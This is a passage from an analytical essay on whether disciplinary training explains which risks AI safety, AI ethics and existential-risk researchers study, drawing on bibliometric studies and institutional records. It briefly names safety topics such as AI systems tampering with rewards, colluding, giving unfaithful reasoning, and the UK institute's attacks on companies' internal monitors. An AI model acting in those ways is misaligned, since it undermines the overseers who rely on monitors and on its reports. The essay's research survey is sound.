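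Transhumanists see value in using technology to create beings with longer and richer lives than humans can have. Total utilitarians seek the greatest possible sum of well-being, so they count a happy person who might exist in a million years as much as one alive today. Strong longtermists believe that, at least in some situations, people ought to choose whatever is likely to have the best effects on the far future.

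Cremer and Kemp argue that these beliefs are built into the field's definitions. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential for "desirable future development", and he identifies that potential with advanced technology. By this definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war, a classification many people would find absurd.

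These beliefs also affect which dangers seem to deserve attention. In one argument, Bostrom supposes a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will live in the future, which gives an expected 10⁵² people. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would then be worth 10³² lives, far more than the number of people now alive. Anyone who accepts this reasoning has grounds to look for anything that might kill everyone, however unlikely. Cremer and Kemp think this favours studying AI over climate change. Researchers can imagine many ways for a future AI system to cause extinction and have little evidence to rule them out, whereas decades of data limit what anyone can plausibly say about the climate.

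People with any training can hold these values, so none of this is a claim about disciplines. Cremer and Kemp's only explicit statement about training is that "analytic moral philosophers" dominate the field at its highest levels, and they give no staff figures to support it.

Their own evidence also suggests that a philosophical education does not produce these values. They cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. Fewer still would be total utilitarians, so a philosopher picked at random would probably reject the techno-utopian approach. If the philosophers at FHI mostly accepted it, that is more likely because people with these values wanted to work there and Bostrom wanted to hire them. Replacing them with sociologists who shared those values might change the methods but leave the priorities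 much the same.

Cremer and Kemp's complaint about methods comes closer to describing a disciplinary blind spot. Many writers on existential risk go through a list of hazards and ask whether each could kill everyone. Researchers on disasters and climate change also ask who is exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable they are and whether the response might make things worse. These extra questions can change which dangers look serious. A list of hazards draws attention to supervolcanoes, for example, but a much smaller eruption could be catastrophic if it damaged infrastructure the whole world depends on.

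One of the few alternatives that Cremer and Kemp mention does support the weak claim about disciplines, because people from another discipline brought in a framework that the founders had not used. In 2018 Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, who all worked in a law faculty, proposed analysing existential risk in terms of hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures. Lauta was a specialist in disaster law. But newcomers who bring a different framework may still have little effect on what others do. By May 2021, Cremer and Kemp could find only 24 citations of the 2018 paper, compared with 1,046 for two of Bostrom's. Bostrom's papers were much older, but each still had about five times as many citations per year since publication.

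Cremer and Kemp want the field to recruit people with more varied backgrounds and beliefs, and to submit its policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens. Their claim that diverse groups judge more accurately relies partly on Hong and Page's theorem, so it shares the weaknesses Thompson found there. Their moral argument, that people should have a say in which risks others take on their behalf, does not depend on the theorem.

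### What the critics' critics said

Cremer and Kemp granted that being unpopular does not make a moral view false, but they thought it risky to rely on a single unrepresentative view when so much is uncertain. One early reader still objected that they treated minority opinions with special suspicion. The reader argued that being in the minority is very weak evidence of being wrong, since a few centuries ago most people held abhorrent views about women, animals and people of other races, and the few who disagreed were right.

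A defender of the paper conceded this and argued more narrowly that all groups make mistakes, but a group's characteristics influence which ones, so a small and unusual group should find out how similar groups have gone wrong. This claim is easier to defend. It is also more useful for studying disciplines, because it concerns particular errors, such as preferring dangers that researchers can analyse by reasoning alone, and does not treat the members' similarity as an error in itself.

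The same critic asked whether the argument would also condemn the IPCC, whose authors are hardly representative of humanity either, and whether a citizens' assembly should replace it. Cremer answered that the paper had never proposed replacing experts with citizens, and that many countries already hold citizens' assemblies on climate change without aiming to take over the IPCC's role. Another reader, otherwise sympathetic to the paper, worried that democratic control of funding would make it impossible to support neglected causes, since causes that most people favour are seldom neglected.

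Cremer also said that more than 20 people had reviewed the paper before publication, about half of them chosen because the authors expected them to disagree. Some reviewers said that the field was already intellectually diverse and that no techno-utopian approach existed. According to Cremer, these reviewers then tried to stop the paper's publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. She did not know whether that fear was justified.

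In her experience, the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money or time. This is one author's impression of about two dozen people, several of whom had reason to feel attacked, but it suggests that loyalty to a movement and dependence on its funders affected the reaction more than the reviewers' disciplines did. A philosopher and a programmer hoping for grants from the same foundation would have had the same reason to keep quiet.

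### Calls for more disciplines

In *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022), Lalitha Sundaram, Matthijs Maas and SJ Beard also asked what the field would have to change. Jehn and colleagues say the paper sets out seven issues that the field must resolve to achieve its potential. They also cite it on the consequences of concentrating so much of the work in a few institutions.

The following year, a joint FHI and CSER workshop led to a public appeal for variety. The *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman, Beard and colleagues, 2023) names disciplines that the field often neglects: science and technology studies, political science, peace and conflict studies, archaeology, anthropology and sociology. Its 18 signatories include people who were already prominent in the field, such as Sandberg, Maas and Jehn.

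Their main argument resembles Kitcher's about the chemists. The evidence on existential risk is too thin to show that any one approach is best, so the field should pursue several rather than rely on one. They also want more people to have a say in which approaches get support, a decision that a few funders now largely make. They accept that a more varied community would require time and money, argue more, and take longer to agree on priorities.

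The signatories do not say which dangers researchers have missed for lack of an archaeologist or a sociologist, so the statement is weak evidence of a disciplinary blind spot, although it was a declaration of support and not a study. One commenter asked for a list of what the field under-represents, including the views that should remain under-represented. Another suspected that the signatories wanted only the kinds of diversity that appeal to the political left, and would not welcome supporters of Donald Trump. Futerman rejected this as unfair. The objection does expose a difficulty, however, because the case for hedging bets gives no rule for deciding which approaches are too poor to bet on.

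One commenter, who evidently knew CSER from the inside, wrote that its founders had intended it to be pluralistic, but its more activist groups had become so visible that outsiders mistook their outlook for the whole centre's. The commenter said that the majority at all-staff meetings regularly rejected that outlook, and that the louder groups crowded out quieter researchers with other unorthodox views. If this account is accurate, publication counts can make a centre look more uniform than its staff are, and hiring from the neglected disciplines would not be enough to get their ideas heard.

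## The AI safety and AI ethics literatures

Critics often treat the split between AI safety and AI ethics as a sign that researchers' backgrounds determine which dangers they study. Both literatures contain thousands of papers, so researchers can measure how separate they are and compare the result with what chance would produce. Several researchers have tried this since 2025 and found clear differences in subject matter, but hardly any of them recorded what the papers' authors had trained in.

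### Who writes with whom

The largest study of the split is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller released in December 2025. They started with 102,329 papers that twelve conferences had published since 2020. Nine of the conferences cover AI in general or language processing, two specialise in AI ethics, and one in machine learning security.

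To find papers, Roytburg and Miller searched for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". In a trial on papers they had labelled by hand, the search found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but it also returned many irrelevant ones. They therefore used a language model to check, from each title and abstract, whether safety or ethics was the main topic, which left 6,442 papers.

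Roytburg and Miller labelled a paper "pure" safety if it had only safety keywords, pure ethics if it had only ethics keywords, and mixed if it had both. They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They labelled each author in the same way, based on all of that person's papers in the collection combined. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

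Their main result is a homophily of 83.1%, the share of links that join authors on the same side. They also measured how much the two sides rely on a few people to connect them, and how many steps apart the authors are.

An invented network of six authors shows how these measures work. A, B and C write about safety, while X, Y and Z write about ethics. Within each group, every author has written with the other two. The only link between the groups is a paper by C and X. Six of the seven links join authors in the same group, so homophily is 86%. Every shortest path from a safety author to an ethics author goes through C and X. Five of the nine cross-group pairs are within two steps of each other. For example, A and X are two steps apart, while A and Y are three.

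These figures mean little without a null model. The simplest one keeps every link and assigns the labels at random. In the six-author network, random labels reduce homophily to 40% on average. But C or X still lies on 87% of the shortest paths between the groups, because they are the best-connected authors however the labels are assigned.

| Measure | Six authors | Six authors, labels shuffled | Real network | Real network, labels shuffled |
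|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links that join authors on the same side | 86% | 40% | 83.1% | about 50% |
| Cross-group shortest paths that include the best-connected authors | 100% | 87% | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Cross-group pairs within two steps (six authors) or five steps (real network) | 56% | 73% | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Roytburg and Miller report only that their homophily figure is far above chance, so the 50% is an estimate for two sides of roughly equal size. The other percentages for the real network are theirs.

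### How separate the two sides are

In the real network, the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is still 52.9%. Most of this concentration is therefore unrelated to the divide, because a few people with a great many co-authors will lie on most of the paths between any two groups.

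Roytburg and Miller also call the connection fragile, because the paths through the top 1% disappear once they remove the 100 authors with the most links. But 100 people is more than twice the top 1%, and the same paths also disappear in the shuffled network. *What holds AI safety together?*, which maps who wrote 200 AI safety papers, describes a seemingly similar pattern within AI safety, where the network depends on a few researchers with several affiliations. The social science PhD students who wrote it were still asking readers to check their data, so the comparison is provisional.

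The distances between authors are better evidence of a divide, but the divide they show is small. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. The rate is 23.6% for pairs of safety authors and 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics author is more likely to be within five steps of a randomly chosen safety author than of another ethics author. Within seven steps, the cross-group rate is only one percentage point below the average of the two within-group rates, and the difference is no longer statistically significant.

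The gap from chance is much larger for homophily, but Roytburg and Miller label authors by what they have written, including the papers they wrote together. A pure safety author has no paper in the collection with an ethics keyword, and a pure ethics author has none with a safety keyword, so the two can't have written a paper in the collection together. A network of pure authors would therefore have a homophily of 100%, whoever they were and whatever their disciplines.

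About 17% of the links in the real network cross between the two sides, so the sides must include mixed authors, presumably placed on the side they lean toward. Roytburg and Miller describe the other 83% as links between authors who work exclusively on safety or on ethics, which doesn't fit their own labels.

Sorting mixed authors by which way they lean reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, so authors have no preference. Two authors have three papers each, including one they wrote together, and each author is labeled with the topic of most of their papers. Because the shared paper counts toward both labels, the labels match 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% if the authors shared no papers. If they share two papers, the labels match 75% of the time. Large teams add to the effect, because one paper with ten authors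 creates 45 links between co-authors.

Shuffling the authors' labels doesn't correct for this, because it breaks the connection between the labels and the papers they came from. A fairer null model would shuffle the papers' topics and then recompute every author's label. Another solution would be to label the two authors in each link using only the papers they didn't write together.

Roytburg and Miller drew a second network that mostly avoids the problem. Its points are papers, and a link joins two papers that share an author. Each paper's label comes from its own text, so sharing an author does not automatically give two papers the same label. Homophily is lower here, at 71.2%, but still well above the half or so that chance would produce, so authors do tend to stay on one side.

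Authors don't keep very strictly to one literature, though. Of those with two or more papers, 51% are mixed. If papers were assigned to authors at random, about 59% of authors with two papers would be mixed, and the figure would be higher for those with more. The real figure is lower, as it should be if people specialise, but not dramatically lower. The 51% may also overstate how many people work on both subjects, because one stray keyword is enough to make an author mixed. The safety list includes words as general as "validation", and the ethics list includes "transparency".

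Co-authorship also can't show who reads whom. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) cites Roytburg and Miller's study as evidence that each community mostly cites itself, and argues from this that conferences should choose reviewers separately for different kinds of alignment research. But Roytburg and Miller deliberately avoided using citations because they considered them a noisy signal. Two communities that never write papers together could still read each other closely, and they could cite each other mainly to disagree.

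### Which risks each literature covers

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, a March 2026 paper by Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, compares the contents of 3,550 papers to show which dangers each side studies, which a network of authors reveals little about. The 1,770 ethics papers are all those published since 2018 by the two main AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh collected 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from the output of 35 organisations and some individual researchers.

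The two authors listed 60 ethics risks and 56 safety risks. One of them then read every title and abstract, in random order, and assigned up to three risks to each paper.

Some risks appeared almost only in the ethics papers, such as software that manages workers, unequal environmental harm, data collection without consent, and automated decisions that people cannot challenge. Others appeared almost only in the safety papers, such as AI systems that tamper with their own reward signals, improve themselves repeatedly, collude with one another, or give written reasoning that does not reflect how they reached an answer.

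Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also found seven kinds of risk that both literatures cover, although the concerns usually differ. The table shows five of the seven.

| Shared subject | Main concern in ethics papers | Main concern in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of what a system does | Whether people can understand a decision and act on it | Whether researchers can understand, monitor and control the system |
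| Tests and benchmarks | Fair outcomes | Poor performance, misuse and uncontrollable abilities |
| Governance | Liability and accountability | Reliability throughout a system's life |
| Training data | Where the data came from, including copyrighted or abusive material | What the system memorises and how well it generalises |
| Conditions that change after training | Whether the system is still fair | Whether the system still works |

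The other two are malicious use and mistaken assumptions about what a system needs to do or is able to do.

The two literatures differ more in their remedies than in the risks they study. Ethics researchers frequently use participatory methods, in which the people affected by a system help to study or design it, but these methods are almost completely absent from the safety papers. Ethics researchers had not taken up monitoring a model's written reasoning. These differences resemble the disagreement over methods in the survey by Bo and colleagues, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did not record anyone's training, so they can't show that training explains them.

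The selection of papers could also have produced some of the contrast. The collection excluded safety papers about a single application, such as safe AI for electrical grids, but included all the ethics conferences' papers. Software that manages workers is arguably a single application, so safety papers about it might have been excluded, making the subject look more neglected than it is.

The coding also has a weakness, because one person assigned all the risks and nobody can tell how often a second reader would have disagreed. Roytburg and Miller did measure agreement on their simpler decision about which papers to include, and their two readers agreed on 111 of 120. Agreement would probably be lower when choosing among more than a hundred risks, many of which overlap. The broad contrast between the literatures should still hold, because it also appears in a count of the words they use.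 For example, "injustice" is typical of the ethics papers and "backdoor" of the safety papers. The finer claims about which risks are missing are less certain.

The two literatures are also becoming more alike. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close the safety and ethics papers were in each year. The two groups have grown closer, mostly because safety papers have moved towards the typical ethics paper. If safety researchers are taking up questions from ethics without retraining, that counts against the strong claim about disciplines. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound the same. Both communities have also had a new subject in common since chatbots became popular, which would make their vocabularies more similar even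 if their concerns remained different.

### What counts as AI safety

Some of these safety papers came from an earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, which had a different purpose. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) wanted to find out whether AI safety research is mainly about existential risk, as many people in the public debate assume. They searched two large databases of academic literature in November 2023, added papers that cited influential works or were cited by them, and ended up with 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed.

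Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, which covers systems that fail because their data contain errors or unusual cases. The next most common was a lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing how a system reaches its decisions. The papers that directly discuss existential risk make up only part of the least common type, undesirable behaviour. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely an extension of ordinary safety engineering, like that in aviation or nuclear power.

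Philosophers may have inspired the field, but their fears about superintelligence do not set the agenda for everyone who works on AI safety. Most of these papers are about engineering problems that a philosopher would be unlikely to choose. The range of concerns is still narrow, since few of the eight types have much to do with work, politics or inequality.

The method favours this result, however. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. "Robust" is a standard term in statistics for methods that cope with bad data, so it isn't surprising that bad data ranked first. They removed papers whose stated motivation had no clear connection to safe AI, which should have reduced the problem. But they also left out online forums such as LessWrong, where people who worry about extinction publish much of their work,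 and they acknowledge that this limits what the review can show.

A broader definition of AI safety gives very different results. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research on new technologies, counts work as AI safety research if it aims to make AI systems do what they are supposed to "with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This covers robustness, explanations, human control and alignment with human values. It also covers unwanted bias, which most other studies would put under AI ethics.

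ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. ETO estimated these figures using software it trained to imitate its staff's judgements, but the software's errors could not plausibly explain the whole difference between 45,000 and the totals in the other studies.

| Study | How a paper qualifies as AI safety | Period | Safety papers |
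|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Broad definition, applied by software to English-language AI research | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Safety keywords only, at one of twelve conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,874 |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2026) | In the earlier review, or by selected organisations and researchers | up to July 2025 | 1,780 |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) | Database search, mostly peer-reviewed | up to November 2023 | 383 |

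The definition of AI safety can determine whether its researchers appear to ignore bias, before anyone counts a paper. ETO's definition includes research on bias, so by that definition they don't ignore it. Roytburg and Miller classify papers as ethics based on words such as "racial bias", which leads to the opposite answer. Because both answers follow from the definitions, neither shows what the researchers care about.

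ETO's definition is narrower than the others in some respects. It excludes research on side effects that a deployed system does not cause directly, such as an article on how widespread use of AI might eventually destabilise governments, which is ETO's own example. It also excludes philosophical arguments about what fairness means and most research on public policy. The hypothetical institute's five papers on wages and unemployment, described in the first section, would probably be excluded too. A critic who used ETO's data could therefore report that AI safety researchers do not study unemployment, even if some of them write mostly about that subject.

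Political scientists and philosophers write much of the work that ETO leaves out, so a count based on its definition will make the field look more technical than it is. If a study using this definition finds that computer scientists write most AI safety research and that the research is mostly about technical problems, both findings will be partly a result of the definition. ETO acknowledges that no objective definition exists and that people with a narrower idea of AI safety may have a different body of research in mind.

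The choice of definition also changes which institutions appear to make up the field. Large research universities are among the most prolific under ETO's definition. Carnegie Mellon University produced 646 articles and Tsinghua University 588 between 2019 and 2024, according to ETO's *ai safety* page. A criticism of how small AI safety institutes recruit would not apply to these universities.

### Computer scientists on both sides

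All these studies sort people or papers by topic, conference or employer, not by training, so they don't show that engineers are on one side and sociologists on the other.

Most authors at the AI ethics conferences seem to have been computer scientists too. In *Are AI Ethics Conferences Different and More Diverse*, Acuna and Liang compared 381 papers from FAccT and AIES between 2018 and 2020 with 14,179 from ten leading computer science conferences. They assigned each author to the field in which that author had published most over the previous ten years.

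| Main field of authors | AI ethics conferences | Computer science conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 46% | 36% |
| Artificial intelligence | 24% | 52% |
| Both together | 70% | 88% |

The AI ethics literature has roots in critical theory and the social study of science, but economics, psychology, sociology and medicine each accounted for only about 1% of authors at the ethics conferences. A quarter of the authors at these conferences also published at the computer science conferences. The mix of fields was still significantly more varied at the ethics conferences than at the computer science ones, and it was becoming more varied.

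These figures are old, and the ethics conferences may have changed since, but Roytburg and Miller's more recent collection suggests the same pattern. Only 1,349 of their papers came from FAccT and AIES. Even if all of those were pure ethics, at least 1,610 of the 2,959 pure ethics papers, or 54%, appeared at conferences on AI, language processing or security. Social scientists do publish at such conferences, but they are not the typical authors there.

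If most authors in both literatures are computer scientists, a computer science degree can't explain the divide between them. Narrower differences in training might explain it, such as whether people learned to build models or to study how others use them. Differences in values, employers or friends might also explain it.

A minority from other fields could also have influence out of proportion to its size. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) surveyed people involved in the conference and describes the disciplinary variety of the conference's reviewers as a possible difficulty for peer review. A computer scientist who expects a sociologist to review a paper may write a different paper, and a count of authors would not capture that effect.

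### The closest study to a direct test

In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) classified researchers by discipline. They analysed 101,919 papers on AI posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2014 and 2024, and looked up every author's earlier publications. They assigned an author to a single broad area, such as computer science and engineering, if at least 90% of those publications were in it, and otherwise to the author's two most common areas.

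They then trained software to recognise sentences that mention ethical values or social problems. Of the papers by teams that included someone from the social sciences or humanities, 35% had a main research question about society, compared with 8% of papers by teams made up entirely of computer scientists and engineers. Sentences about society made up 20.9% of the abstract, introduction and conclusion in the first group's papers and 7.8% in the second group's.

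The weak claim about disciplines predicts this difference, which is large, but some of it comes from other differences between the teams. When Markus and colleagues compared papers from the same year and subfield, and adjusted for team size and paper length, the 13-point gap in sentences shrank to 5.6 points. It shrank further, to 2.7, when they required only 80% of an author's publications to be in one area. The gap never disappeared, but its size depends a good deal on who counts as a social scientist.

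The direction of causation is also unclear. A team may invite a political scientist because it already wants to study hate speech. Publications are also an imperfect guide to training, for much the same reason that Roytburg and Miller's labels are. A computer scientist who has written about society in one paper out of eight could count as partly a social scientist, and the study would then show that people who used to write about society continue to do so.

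The changes over time are harder to reconcile with the strong claim. Teams of computer scientists and engineers wrote 49.0% of all sentences about society in 2014 and 71.2% in 2024. Over the same period, the share from teams with social scientists or humanists (but nobody from the natural sciences or medicine) fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. The computer science teams did not become a larger part of the literature, and the literature as a whole did not become steadily more concerned with society. These teams must therefore have written about society more often than before, by about 45% if the other figures were flat.

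Markus and colleagues suggest several reasons. Leading conferences had begun to ask researchers about the social effects of their work, and some funders had made similar demands. Researchers had also moved from basic methods to practical uses. A third possibility is that more people were combining computing with social science, and that some of them still counted as computer scientists. If so, the claim about disciplines would still hold in part, because the people would have changed even though their label had not. The demands from conferences and funders are closer to a change of mandate, like the governments' request that led the IPCC to study 1.5°C of warming.

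This evidence does not show that the computer scientists covered the same dangers as social scientists would have. The software counts any concern with society, from medical imaging to misinformation, and can count a paper that mentions political tweets only in passing, as data. Markus and colleagues examined three common topics, including gender and race, and found that the mixed teams' papers were on average more relevant to the topic. The computer science teams still produced more of the highly relevant papers, because they produced so many more papers overall. A measure of topics also can't detect whether someone has written hundreds of papers on reducing racial bias in a classifier without asking whether anyone should use the classifier.

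### What a direct test would need

A direct test would look up researchers' degrees in CVs and theses instead of inferring their fields from their papers. At least two readers would then code the risks in each paper without seeing who wrote it. They would need to apply the same rules to both communities and cover the same range of outlets, including the forums where safety researchers publish.

The biggest complication would be employers, because their influence on what people study can look like an effect of training. Suppose that 35% of university ethics centres' papers on AI and 5% of companies' are about bias, whoever writes them (all these figures are invented). Suppose also that philosophers write five out of six of their papers at the centres and the rest at companies, while computer scientists do the reverse. Then 30% of the philosophers' papers and 10% of the computer scientists'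 would be about bias, even though training had no effect on what people study once they have a job. Training might still affect which job they get.

The useful comparison is therefore between people with different degrees in the same team, in the same year and with the same funding. Any remaining differences could still come from values, so the researchers would also have to ask people which dangers had worried them before they were hired. It would be even better to follow teams whose mix of disciplines changed for an unrelated reason, as happened at the universities that Truffa and Wong studied.

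Roytburg and Miller have published their data, as have Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, so someone could look up the degrees of a few hundred authors in each literature without collecting the papers again.

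## AI companies and government institutes: whom they hire and what they study

Employers rarely publish their staff's degrees, so it is hard to compare people who have different training but the same employer. Job adverts, research agendas and papers give some idea of whom employers want to hire and what those people do. Some of the best records come from the UK's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, and METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced AI systems.

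### An early call for social scientists

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, researchers at the AI company OpenAI, argued that their field was missing a discipline, because anyone who wants to train AI to do what people want has to study people. Human judges are biased and emotional, they wrote, and only experiments can show how much this matters when they assess an AI system's answers.

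Irving and Askell's main example was debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue about the right answer and a human judge picks the winner. Debate works only if the better answer tends to win, and AI systems could not yet argue well enough to test this. In a passage reproduced in *OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, Irving and Askell complained that safety research was often limited to simple tasks such as video games. They proposed having people play the parts of the AI systems, an idea Askell (2019) also presented in a talk.

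Under this plan, social scientists would apply their methods to a question that machine learning researchers had already chosen. Their role would not include looking for new dangers.

Irving and Askell announced that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring social scientists full time. Few such jobs existed, though. A later informal guess was that the field had room for at most two new people a year, who would need to be outstanding quantitative cognitive scientists.

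*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) also describes ways company researchers have found to rely less on human judges. In some experiments, one language model grades another against written principles. In others, a weak model supervises a stronger one, to imitate a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. These experiments use machines in place of people, the reverse of what Irving and Askell had wanted. Using machines costs less and leaves less work for psychologists.

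### What the companies published

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024 on how to build AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or help people misuse them. They assigned each paper to one of eleven approaches. The table compares some of their results with a later count of 2,328 AI safety papers at the three main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The categories match only roughly. For example, red-teaming is a separate category in the conference count, and including it under robustness would add 12 points to that figure.

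| Approach | Company papers, 2022 to July 2024 | Conference safety papers, 2019 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training with human feedback, and helping people oversee AI | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 13% | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 11% | 2% |
| Dangers from AI systems interacting | 0% | 2% |
| Deliberately built examples of misbehaving models | 1% | 0.2% |
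| Control of models that may be untrustworthy | 0% | 0.4% |

People trained in machine learning could work on almost any of these approaches, so hiring them can't explain why the companies published 31 papers on human feedback and none on control.

Commercial interest is a better explanation than hiring for what AI companies study. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to embarrass the company. Delaney and colleagues assessed how far each safety approach would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. They expected companies to keep neglecting research on dangers from interacting systems, deliberately built examples of misbehaviour, and systems that are safe by design. But they made these assessments alongside their count of papers, so the match between incentives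 and papers is not an independent test. They also set aside the values of staff and leaders, although the founders of all three companies had wanted to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

The study can't show whether company researchers neglected unemployment or discrimination, because it covered only technical work on building safe systems. It also missed unpublished research, which companies may keep secret for commercial or security reasons.

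The clearest change since 2024 is in control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it has goals its makers did not intend. In July 2026 the UK institute described how it attacks the monitors that leading AI companies run internally, to see what the monitors miss. Control had become part of how these companies operate, although they had published nothing on it two years earlier. They did not need to recruit from a new discipline, because control is largely machine learning work. The conference count includes only nine papers on control, so it would hardly have revealed the change.

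### Safety organisations and their funders

About 600 of the conference safety papers have a confirmed link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder. Google DeepMind researchers wrote or co-wrote 107 papers, OpenAI researchers 74 and Anthropic researchers 51, including papers led by people elsewhere. The share of safety papers with such a link fell from 5 of 9 in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the recent growth has therefore come from researchers outside these organisations, so the organisations' hiring can't explain what the whole field studies.

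These figures are a lower limit. The compilers searched for a fixed list of organisations on each paper's first page and near the start of its acknowledgements, and they estimate that they missed about 10% of the affiliations. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, and the full text of 45 papers was unavailable. A language model used titles and abstracts to identify safety papers, and it classified fairness separately. The count also excludes preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, and it does not record what anyone trained in.

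Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, while the next most common philanthropic funder appears in 10. A foundation with so large a share could influence what researchers study, but acknowledgements can't show whether it chose the topics or supported people who were already working on them.

METR does not depend on a single funder of this kind. According to METR, its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It earns a small part of its income by advising the European Union's AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

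METR's purpose is to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Donors who care more about AI's effect on wages have little reason to support it and can fund another organisation instead. Funders may therefore have the most influence when they decide which organisations can exist, and that influence may be hard to see in any one organisation's decisions.

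METR's recruitment follows from the same purpose. When it placed one of its adverts for a research lead, it had already chosen the threat to be studied. The job includes working out when to expect "high-stakes catastrophic misalignment", which means that a system pursues the wrong goals with disastrous results.

In November 2026 METR listed 25 technical staff by name, without their degrees. The biographies of two people who have worked there suggest that their earlier interests mattered more than their disciplines. Megan Kinniment, a METR researcher, studied physics and then spent time at two institutes concerned with catastrophic risk, one of them the Future of Humanity Institute (MATS, *Megan Kinniment*). Josh Clymer, a former member of staff, worked on threat models and had previously managed projects at the Center for AI Safety (METR, *Josh Clymer*). Two people are too few to generalize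 from, but one could have predicted Kinniment's study of AI agents from the time at those institutes and not from the physics degree.

SecureBio, another evaluator, employs virologists as well as machine learning researchers. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that the organization's AI team tripled in size in 2025 and concentrated on whether AI models increase people's ability to do biological harm. Comparing SecureBio with METR would show a strong correlation between the disciplines of their staff and the dangers they study, but this could be entirely because each organization hired people suited to the dangers it had already chosen to study.

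### The UK institute and its change of remit

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a staff of about 100 from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, including weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. The institute's *About* page lists more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. In mid-2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Its chief scientist was Irving, who had called for social scientists at OpenAI.

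Most of the institute's staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and the New York Times reports that many turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies. People who give up that much money probably already worry about AI's dangers, whatever they studied at university.

In 2025 the UK government changed the institute's remit along with its name, a rare example of an existing staff receiving a new charter. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) had listed four priorities: misuse, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. It explicitly included biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the effects on society. In the 2025 announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also created a team to study criminal misuse, such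 as fraud and images of child sexual abuse.

Ministers and critics disagreed about how much this mattered. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. The remit still included the danger from AI systems themselves, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025). But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

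The AI Security Institute's *Blog* gives some support to Hogarth. It lists 25 posts from before the change and 72 from then until late October 2026, and none of their titles or summaries mentions bias or discrimination. A post may have covered bias without mentioning it in the summary, and the institute doesn't blog about everything it does. Still, bias seems to have received little attention during the 15 months it was in the remit.

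The formal mandate therefore explains less than the announcement suggests, and something else had probably kept the institute away from bias before 2025. It could have been the staff's training, since people from security agencies and machine learning may not think first of discrimination. It could equally have been the leaders' preferences or ministers' unwritten wishes. The blog doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does rule out the possibility that the staff studied bias until the government stopped them.

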